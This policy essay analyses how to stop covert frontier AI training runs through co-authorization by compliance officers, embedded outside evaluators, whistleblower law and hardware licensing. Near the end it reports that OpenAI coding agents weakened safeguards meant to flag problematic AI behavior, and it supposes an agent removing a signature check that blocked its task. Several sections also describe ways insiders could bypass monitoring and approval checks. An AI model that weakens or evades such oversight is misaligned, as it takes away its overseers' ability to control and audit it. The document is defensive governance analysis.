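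Leniency weakens deterrence, because a wrongdoer who can escape punishment by confessing has less to fear from trying. A regulator could limit this by offering immunity only to people who confess before the run is finished, or only to those who did not organize it. Leniency also gives no reason to confess to someone who faces no penalty, such as a chief executive whom the law could not reach. An officer or engineer who feared prosecution might still confess if they could contact the regulator safely.

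## Shared authorization and outside evaluators at AI developers

AI developers already use two-person control, mainly to stop one employee from copying a model's weights or changing important software. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Outside evaluators matter more than a second employee if a company's leadership wants to hide a training run, because executives can't give orders to someone employed elsewhere.

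### What needs a second employee's approval

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a February 2026 risk report that employees need a second employee's approval to access model weights or other sensitive resources. An attacker who controls one person or one account should therefore not be able to gain access. Anthropic also uses controls that don't require a second person, such as limits on how fast data can leave sensitive parts of its network. These limits make copying a model of several terabytes slower and more conspicuous.

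People also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases. These reviews cover most of the code that Anthropic uses directly to develop models or run its infrastructure, but only some research code. A Claude model checks proposed changes too, partly to see whether they do what their authors claim. An employee would probably have to get a change to the chip-allocation software past a reviewer, but might be able to submit a covert run as an ordinary research job without that review.

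None of the ten security controls that Anthropic highlights requires a second person to approve the start of a training run. Anthropic does require a second approval for "other sensitive resources", which could include large blocks of chips. It does not say what these resources are, and it redacted some details of the rule for public safety reasons.

These controls are designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic says they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who runs large training jobs would almost certainly be in that group. Anthropic also excludes state programs that specifically target the company, including by compromising an insider. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* again has sections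 on weight security and code review.

Other developers have published similar rules, though some are now fairly old. In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Google has described software called Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that someone has reviewed a program's code before it runs in Google's data centers. Google presented it mainly as a way to protect users' data from insiders, so it may not apply to Google DeepMind's training runs. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework would restrict access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts, but it does not require two of them to act together.

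None of these rules, as published, requires a second person to approve the start of a large training run. Several managers presumably have to agree before a developer commits thousands of chips for months. That would hinder an employee acting alone, but the managers all answer to the leadership, which might want to hide a run.

### How approvals become routine

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, its programming tool that can edit files and run commands, shows how quickly people stop paying attention to approvals. Claude Code usually asks the user before running a command that is not on the user's approved list. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command users see is harmless. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without asking.

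A second check is prone to false alarms. Another Claude model examines at least 10% of the tool's edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and flags about 10,000 cases a week. Software filters out common mistakes and summarizes the rest. A researcher then reviews the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or 0.2% of the flagged cases. In tests, the monitoring model caught 91% to 100% of planted attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filter that discards flags.

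These checks guard against misbehaving AI models, and the stakes of each approval are much lower than for a large training run. But a compliance officer who approved hundreds of ordinary runs without seeing a suspicious one could easily develop the same habits as Claude Code's users. A rule that covered only the largest runs would give the officer fewer requests and more time for each.

### Staff screening and RAND's security levels

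In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of employees and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. Vetting recruits resembles the investigation at the start of the PRP. Anthropic's security team monitors the company's servers and devices for signs of malicious insiders. This is closer to the PRP's continuing observation, but it would miss signs that appear elsewhere, such as a sudden debt or a conversation in a bar.

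The best-known proposal for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND published in 2024. They defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
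| 5 | The same hackers' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues recommended, among other things, that developers give fewer people access to model weights and set up programs against insider threats. Developers did not have to adopt RAND's security levels. In 2025 Google DeepMind began using them in its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic uses its own scale. Its February 2026 protections do not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, so they seem to fall short of RAND's third level on that point.

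RAND's levels measure how well a developer can prevent theft. A developer could reach the fifth level and still conduct a covert run, since its leadership would not need to steal anything. Very tight security might help the leadership hide the run, because fewer employees would know what the chips were being used for.

### Unauthorized changes to Grok

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed an employee for changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that shapes all of a chatbot's answers. In February users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

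On May 14, Grok began telling users on the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated. xAI said that someone had violated its policies by altering Grok's prompt early that morning and had bypassed its process for reviewing such changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and create a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

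xAI therefore had a review rule in May, but one insider could get past it. The promised checks were meant to make the rule harder to bypass. Publishing the prompts was an unusual addition because it let outsiders look for unwanted instructions, though they could not easily confirm that Grok was using the published version.

The public noticed both changes because Grok was already answering millions of people. A covert training run would have no users to notice it. Outsiders also had only xAI's word that an employee had acted without approval. If a company's covert run was discovered, the company could likewise blame a rogue engineer, and investigators would need records that its leadership could not edit to check that claim.

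### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in September to giving a team of evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators are meant to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

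Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), Amodei promised the evaluators desks, access badges and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control and report what access Anthropic had refused them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) adds that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. That access would help against a covert run only if those teams knew about the run. Executives hiding a run from a regulator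 might well hide it from their own safety staff too.

The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, also named the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The dice-game experiments support this rule, since second players lied much less when they did not profit from a match. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

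METR's earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on October 20 but arranged before Anthropic's October 15 announcement, and it was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

METR learned more with closer access but could publish less of its evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on anything the public could not see.

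METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So an evaluator invited by a developer can at least sometimes contradict that developer.

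That review appeared on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date it assessed. At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 chips could finish a covert run of 10^26 operations in about half that time. The delay may be shorter in the future because METR's team got its closer access only in October.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support for Amodei's plan within hours, according to Ough. Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

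The pilots are more limited than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine a handful of models and selected tests of how they behave. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, with six people for four months.

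The published terms differ in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed questions | Selected models, tests and records |
| What the developer can keep out of print | Non-public information | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by employees | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
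| What the evaluator may disclose about this | Whether important findings relied on redacted material | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI declined |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but a developer with something to hide could use the power to approve staff to reject the most persistent investigators.

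If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. An evaluator who suspected the executives could therefore tell the committee instead, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

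Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the organizations OpenAI chose and notes that nobody forced it to invite them, but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz describes Goodfire's role as much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The rules on talking to employees have drawn criticism. OpenAI has approved a list of employees with whom Apollo Research may speak freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack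 messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

This restriction would be a serious weakness in a search for covert runs. An engineer who had noticed an unexplained training job would be one of an evaluator's best sources, but probably would not speak if the company would hear of it first. Apollo Research is also not allowed to publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal.

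METR's pilot at OpenAI comes closest to inspecting a training run. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model and records from training and monitoring. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI has told METR about the run and agreed to the inspection. To find an undeclared run, METR would need to know what all of OpenAI's chips were doing.

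Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting METR, an outside evaluator, test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered only four weeks, and testing a model does not reveal whether the company is secretly training another.

### Who could block a run

Amodei's evaluators are supposed to verify, report and assess, and neither Transluce nor Apollo Research describes any power to stop a run at OpenAI. An evaluator who objected could publish a warning or appeal to a board. This might embarrass a company into stopping, but training could continue in the meantime. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

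Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, proposed that federal law require developers to hire independent evaluators and that the government have the power to block risky models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

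Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development generally. Amodei would let the government block risky training as well as finished models. Evaluators could supply the evidence for these decisions, which officials outside the company would make.

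The assignment system, which was not law as of December 2026, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Random assignment would also prevent a company from choosing the evaluator most likely to cooperate, which greatly improves the odds in the earlier calculations.

### What California's law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Two-person approval would be one way to protect the weights, but developers may choose others. They must also explain how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require embedded evaluators or a second approval for training.

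The law's protection for whistleblowers is probably more useful against a covert run. It bars a developer from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. A compliance officer employed by the developer would probably qualify. A technician who noticed an unexplained computing job might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An evaluator employed by METR does not seem to be protected, because the provision covers only the developer's own employees.

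Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell their officers and directors about them every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person. This gives some protection to an employee who reports the chief executive, but in a small leadership team the chief executive might still hear about it. Reporting directly to the attorney general would avoid that risk.

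### People in proposals for verifying treaties

If a state ordered the run, its own attorney general might not help. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have therefore looked for ways other states could learn about a covert run from the people involved.

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND proposed six layers of verification for large-scale AI. Three rely on hardware, either security features in the chips or separate devices that monitor them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. They proposed several layers so that a state that defeated the monitoring devices would still have to keep its engineers silent and hide its preparations from foreign spies. Some of the hardware does not exist yet, but states already know how to interview people and recruit informants.

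Akash Wasil and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024 among ten methods for detecting unauthorized training or data centers. They classed whistleblowers as a method that needs little or no cooperation from the suspected state, and inspections of AI developers as one that needs the state's consent.

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can help expose a training run, but co-authorization would add an earlier control by requiring approval before the run starts. It would also give inspectors a specific person to interview. If they found a large run without an approval, they could ask the compliance officer whether anyone had requested one. If they found an approval with a false description of the run, they could ask how the officer had checked it.

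The answers would be unreliable if the officer feared the state. An engineer at an American company can report the company to a regulator and stay in the country, but someone who exposes their own government may have to leave with their family. An agreement could require states to let inspectors interview staff in private, perhaps abroad. Inspectors would still have to decide how far to trust a witness whose relatives had stayed at home.

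## Would a compliance officer's signature make a covert training run need an accomplice?

A compliance officer's signature forces a wrongdoer to find an accomplice only if the chips stay idle without it. A lone employee then needs the officer's help, and a company's leadership needs either the officer or somebody who can switch off the check. But a state that can give orders to the company, the officer and the regulator does not need to recruit anyone else.

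### The rule step by step

Nobody appears to have put such a rule into practice, so its details are still open. One version would have seven steps:

1. The developer declares any run that will exceed the threshold and states its purpose, location, length, number of chips and total operations.
2. The officer estimates the total from the data center's own records before reading the developer's figure.
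3. The officer checks that the run is lawful and that the regulator has received the declaration, and questions the engineers about anything that does not fit.
4. The officer approves or refuses the run, and records the reasons where the developer cannot edit them.
5. An approval takes the form of a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any computer can check. It covers one run, a fixed number of operations and a fixed period.
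6. The software that allocates chips rejects any job that would take a model over the threshold without a valid signature.
7. When the run has used its approved operations, or the approval expires, the chips stop until the officer approves more.

Because California's threshold applies to a model's total training, the software would have to add up every job, including small ones.

The seventh step has no counterpart in a missile launch, which is over in minutes. A run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips would take 58 days at the speed assumed earlier. An officer who approved the run one week at a time would sign nine times, and could stop it partway through if something looked wrong. But the officer could start approving out of habit, so it might be better to require a new approval only when the run changes or exceeds its declared size.

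### A signature on paper and one that machines check

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that ignored this requirement would break a rule, but it would still be technically able to continue the run.

A paper signature still creates evidence, exposes anyone who lies on the form to punishment, and gives an honest engineer something to ask for before starting work. But it does not physically stop anyone willing to break the rule.

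OpenAI has built something closer to an enforced check. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model generates output, and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output also stops. An approval system should likewise block runs when it is down, because otherwise a wrongdoer could start a run by crashing it.

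Control Room covers the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers, but it may not cover the initial training on existing text. OpenAI also owns Control Room, so the company's leadership ultimately controls it.

A cloud company could check signatures for training runs on the chips it rents out. It already records, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now, but they do not cover chips that a developer owns or add up a customer's use across several cloud companies.

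Several researchers want the chips themselves to check for permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to an outside authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The circuit lets its part of the chip work only if it has recently received authorization for that number. A chip in a hidden building with no internet connection would stop when its permission ran out, without needing an "off" signal. According to Ansari, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

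*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar scheme, in which each chip would have a license for a limited number of operations. A regulator or treaty body would issue the licenses, and a large run would need new ones before it could finish. But if each license covered 10^21 operations, which one chip performs in about 12 days, a single chip could do little with it, while 100,000 chips could together perform 10^26 operations before any of them needed a new license. The authorizer would therefore have to know how many licensed chips an owner had and whether they were working together.

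Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to help with this by placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to monitor it and enforce agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes exempting small clusters if the processors could confirm that too little data flowed out for the cluster to be part of a bigger one. It also proposes letting authorities sign particular workloads as safe, but warns that permanent approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge long afterwards. That is another reason for approvals to expire.

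The closest match to co-authorization is a mechanism in Ansari's survey that lets training start only when every required party has signed cryptographically. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who should sign, how signatories should protect their keys, how much delay signing would cause, or what should happen if a signatory does not respond.

Scher and Thiergart describe a similar system, in which chips work only with a valid signature from a verifier. In 2024 they rated its feasibility as medium and expected it to take two to five years. Chips that count their own operations would take longer to become common. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years for them to become widespread enough.

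These options differ mainly in who could get around them:

| Where the check happens | Who could get around it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On a paper form | Anyone who can start a job | Now |
| In the developer's own software | Its administrators, or an executive who instructs them | Probably soon |
| In a cloud company's software | The cloud company, or a developer that owns other chips | Probably soon |
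| In the chips | Someone who can forge a license, tamper with the chips or use older ones | Years away |

The estimates for software are judgments based on the controls that developers and cloud companies already have. No one has tested any of these options against a determined company.

### A lone employee

An enforced signature would be most effective against a lone employee, but it would rarely be needed there. An employee could not occupy 20,000 chips for two months without being noticed by colleagues waiting to use them. With only 1,000 diverted chips, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than three years. An employee's secret project would therefore almost certainly stay below the legal threshold, so the officer would never see it. A developer worried about this could set a much lower threshold for its own staff.

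An employee could instead change what an approved run trained. The officer's signature would still be valid, because it covered only the run's size and chips. To prevent this, the signature could include a digital fingerprint of the training program and its data, so that changing either would invalidate it. But engineers often have to fix problems during a long run, and each fix would then need a new approval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires that the hardware it proposes not interfere with development and debugging. One compromise would be to let engineers make changes freely but send the officer a record of each one.

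The employee might also steal the officer's key. The officer could keep it on a physical device that never leaves their possession, which would make a theft easier to notice.

### A company's leadership

If a company's leaders planned the covert run, they could pressure the officer, replace the officer or bypass the officer altogether.

A company's leadership can most easily pressure a compliance officer whom the company employs. It could offer a bonus, threaten the officer's job, or describe the run as urgent and lawful. If the officer refused, the leadership could move them to other duties and appoint someone more cooperative. The leadership would lose most of these powers if an outside organization employed the officer and the company could not choose the replacement. Replacing an officer should also trigger an automatic report to the regulator that gives the number of any run the departing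 officer had refused.

Bypassing the officer might be easier than corrupting them. Suppose five administrators can each disable the check in the developer's software, and they and the officer each have a 5% chance of agreeing to help. If the leadership could tell who was willing, it would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one helper among the six, compared with 5% if it needed the officer. These figures are invented, and administrators who already take orders from the leadership would probably be more likely to agree. The covert run would still need an accomplice, but that could be an ordinary employee doing what a manager asked.

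For the officer's signature to be the only way to start a training run, someone outside the company has to control the software that checks it. The software should also notify that person of any attempt to change it.

The American nuclear rule gives little guidance here because it protects the president's authority from subordinates, whereas co-authorization would have to restrain the people in charge.

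NATO custody is a closer comparison, since the American custodian and the allied pilot answer to different governments. But the United States owns the bomb and can keep it, whereas a compliance officer would have to withhold chips already in the developer's own building. Requiring an outside license to run the chips would restore some of the custodian's advantage, because having them would no longer be enough to use them.

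METR's team at Anthropic already has an outside employer, but it has no published power to stop a run. If such a team held the approval key, its evaluators would become something like custodians. They would also be responsible for every run they approved, so they might be reluctant to report that one had been a mistake. It would probably be better for one organization to approve runs and another to evaluate the models.

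### A state

A state could order the developer to prepare a run and the officer to approve it. Both signatures would be genuine, and the two people might not think of themselves as conspirators, because their government would have told them the run was legal and secret. An officer employed by the national regulator would be no more able to refuse than one employed by the company.

Another state would need some control over the approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that chips accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the states in an agreement have signed them. States could apply the same method to individual runs.

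Requiring fewer signatures would make delays to legitimate runs less likely, but it would also make forbidden runs easier to approve. Suppose five states belong to the agreement, and each has a 95% chance of approving a legitimate run on time. If all five must sign, a legitimate run is approved on time only 77% of the time. If any four are enough, the figure is about 98%, but a state that wanted approval for a forbidden run would need only three others to sign with it instead of four.

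These figures assume that the states decide independently, which rivals would not. Under a unanimous rule, any one state could block a competitor's run for its own advantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, urge caution with any verification system that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. That would make it harder for one state to shut down another's data centers. But if licenses expired automatically, several states would have to agree to renew them, and states could still obstruct a rival by refusing.

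States would also have to trust the chips. A government would be unlikely to fill its data centers with processors that might contain a backdoor letting a rival watch or control them. The FlexHEG designers want outsiders to be able to verify that there is no backdoor, but they have not demonstrated this.

### Runs that the officer never sees

Baker and colleagues distinguish declared uses of large-scale computing, which inspectors must check, from undeclared uses, which they must find. Co-authorization mainly helps with declared runs, because an officer can refuse only a run that somebody submits or that the software detects.

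An undeclared cluster is outside the system. No compliance officer works there, and its chips may be older models that need no license. Finding one requires other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, watching for unusual electricity use, or receiving a tip.

An officer can do more about a known data center with incomplete records. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, and the officer can account for 95% of their working time. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full-time, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about 230 days. An audit result that seems excellent could therefore leave room for a run that the rule is supposed to prevent. The officer should check the total unexplained computing over several months as well as each day's percentage.

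A developer could split a run into parts that are each below the threshold. A rule can counter this by counting all the computing that goes into one model, as California's definition does. But the officer would then need to know which jobs belong together, and engineers could describe related work as separate projects. Records that trace a model's weights from one job to the next would help if someone other than the developer could check them.

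A developer could also label training as something else. Software can sometimes recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a system that recognized training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested such systems on people trying to disguise their work. A flag from the software could give an officer a reason to ask questions, but the absence of a flag would not prove that a job is harmless.

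Even an honestly described run may be too complicated for the officer to judge. Approving it anyway could make matters worse, because engineers might take the signature to mean that someone competent had checked the run. The rule should treat "I cannot tell" as a refusal until the developer supplies better evidence. The officer would need technical training, direct access to the data center's measurements, and perhaps a small staff.

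### If fifty people already know

Critics could object that a large run already needs many accomplices. Engineers prepare the program and data, technicians keep the chips working, and managers approve the budget. If any of them might talk, requiring a compliance officer's signature seems to add little protection.

An invented example shows when this objection is right. Suppose 50 employees know about a covert run, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay silent is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of a leak is about 39%. Adding another employee with a 1% chance of revealing the run raises the chance of a leak only to about 40%. If the added person is instead an officer with a 30% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak rises to about 58%.

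The officer makes a bigger difference when fewer people know:

| Employees who know | Chance of a leak within a year | With one more employee | With the officer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| 50 | 39% | 40% | 58% |
| 200 | 87% | 87% | 91% |

The officer helps in these examples by being much more likely to talk than the others. An officer who owned shares in the developer, or had nobody safe to tell, would be more like the extra employee.

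It is a strong assumption that employees decide independently whether to talk. Dozens of officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about the same cheating, which suggests that people in a group can influence one another to stay silent. Suppose that in half of all companies no employee would ever talk, while in the other half each employee has a 2% chance of talking. The average chance per employee is still 1%, but the chance of a leak among 50 employees falls from 39% to 32%. Adding an officer from outside the company, whose decision did not depend on its culture, would raise the chance of a leak to 52%.

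Most of the people who work on the run may also not know that it is undeclared. A technician who replaces chips or an engineer who prepares data may have no idea whether anyone has declared it. If only 5 of the 50 knew, the chance of a leak would be 5%.

The developer could be required to show each run's approval to everyone who works on it, with a number they could check on the regulator's website. This would cost very little and would give all 50 employees a way to discover that something was wrong. In the example, it would raise the chance of a leak from 5% to as much as 39%, slightly more than adding the officer would. Doing both would raise it to 58%.

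A leak may also come after the run has finished and the company has the model. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance that one of the 50 employees talks during a 58-day run is only about 8%, or about 13% if the officer also knows. The leak calculation also leaves out that, when the signature is enforced, an officer can prevent the run by refusing to sign, even if they never tell anyone. If the signature is only on paper, the officer can't block the run and can only report it.

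Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect a state trying to avoid whistleblowers to keep the organization small and strengthen its secrecy. Baker and colleagues likewise think the effect of whistleblowing depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices." A developer planning a covert run would have the same reasons to involve as few people as possible.

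### When AI agents do more of the work

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, could reduce that number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of the company's research they now handle. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed the research tasks they received without human help:

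| Task | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

The 79% success rate on monitoring tasks matters most here because a covert run needs monitoring day and night. People at OpenAI still had to step in on about a fifth of these tasks, so a run lasting months would currently need at least a few human participants.

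OpenAI warns that the rise since March may not come only from better agents, because its researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. None of these figures measures how many people a large run requires, but agents are clearly doing more of the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised.

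In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the most capable agents. The question was hypothetical, and the answer does not show that the remaining staff could run everything. But if agents did allow a team of 50 to shrink to 30, with the same 1% risk per employee, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 39% to 26%. Adding the officer to the team of 30 would raise it to 48%.

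If AI agents eventually let two or three executives conduct a training run by themselves, nearly all the employees who would otherwise witness it would no longer be involved. The compliance officer might then be the only person who both knew about the run and had no reason to want it. The same co-authorization rule could therefore matter more in a few years than it does now.

AI agents might become witnesses themselves. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of that time with a few years of work, but might be very hard for more capable ones. It would be a weak safeguard against a company's leaders, who could retrain the agents or lie to them about the work.

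Agents could also damage the approval system. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent that can edit the chip-allocation software might remove a signature check that was blocking a task, even if nobody had told it to. Agents should therefore not be able to use the officer's key or change the software that checks signatures. This restriction would also stop an agent from starting a large run on its own.

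An officer will probably need agents to read thousands of pages of logs. The agents should come from somewhere other than the developer being checked, because a developer that supplied them could influence what the officer noticed.

### Which feature answers which failure

No single feature deals with all the ways the rule could fail:

| Feature | Failure it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
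| Random assignment of officers | The developer chooses a friendly officer | A pool in which most officers are willing |
| Outside employer | Executives order, reward or dismiss the officer | A state that controls the employer |
| Technical skill and direct measurements | The officer approves mislabeled or split work by mistake | Chips that the officer does not know about |
| Protected reporting | The leadership hides a refusal and tries again | An authority that is part of the plot |
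| Signature check controlled from outside | The leadership bypasses the officer | Older chips and undeclared clusters |
| Approvals that all staff can see | Employees work on a covert run without knowing it | Employees who know and stay silent |

Some of these features depend on each other. Random assignment achieves little if the developer decides who is in the pool, and protected reporting achieves little if the officer cannot recognize a suspicious run.

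Technical skill can conflict with independence. The people who best understand large training runs mostly work for AI developers, or may hope to. An officer who expected a well-paid job at a developer might avoid offending it, much as the defense officials in Tirole's example might favor a contractor that could later hire them. The outside employer could prohibit officers from joining a company they had recently checked, but it would probably have to pay them more in return.

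Random assignment also means that an officer who arrives for a single run does not know what is normal in that data center. An officer who stays for years would know, but may become friends with the staff. A regulator could have permanent inspectors measure the computing and a randomly chosen officer decide whether to approve each run. A corrupt inspector could still mislead the officer, so inspectors would also need to rotate, though less often.

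### What the rule would cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If chip time cost $2 an hour, an invented figure, 20,000 idle chips would cost $960,000 a day, or $6.7 million for a week's review. A developer could avoid much of this by declaring the run early and using the chips for other work during the review. Changes during a run would be harder to plan for, so the rule would need a deadline for the officer's answer and a deputy for when the officer was ill. Silence should not count as approval, since a wrongdoer might then get approval just by keeping the officer busy.

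AI developers already accept some delays for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on a model it was preparing to release and held back its largest planned run. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might have reached OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capabilities. A few days of review before a large run would be a modest burden by comparison.

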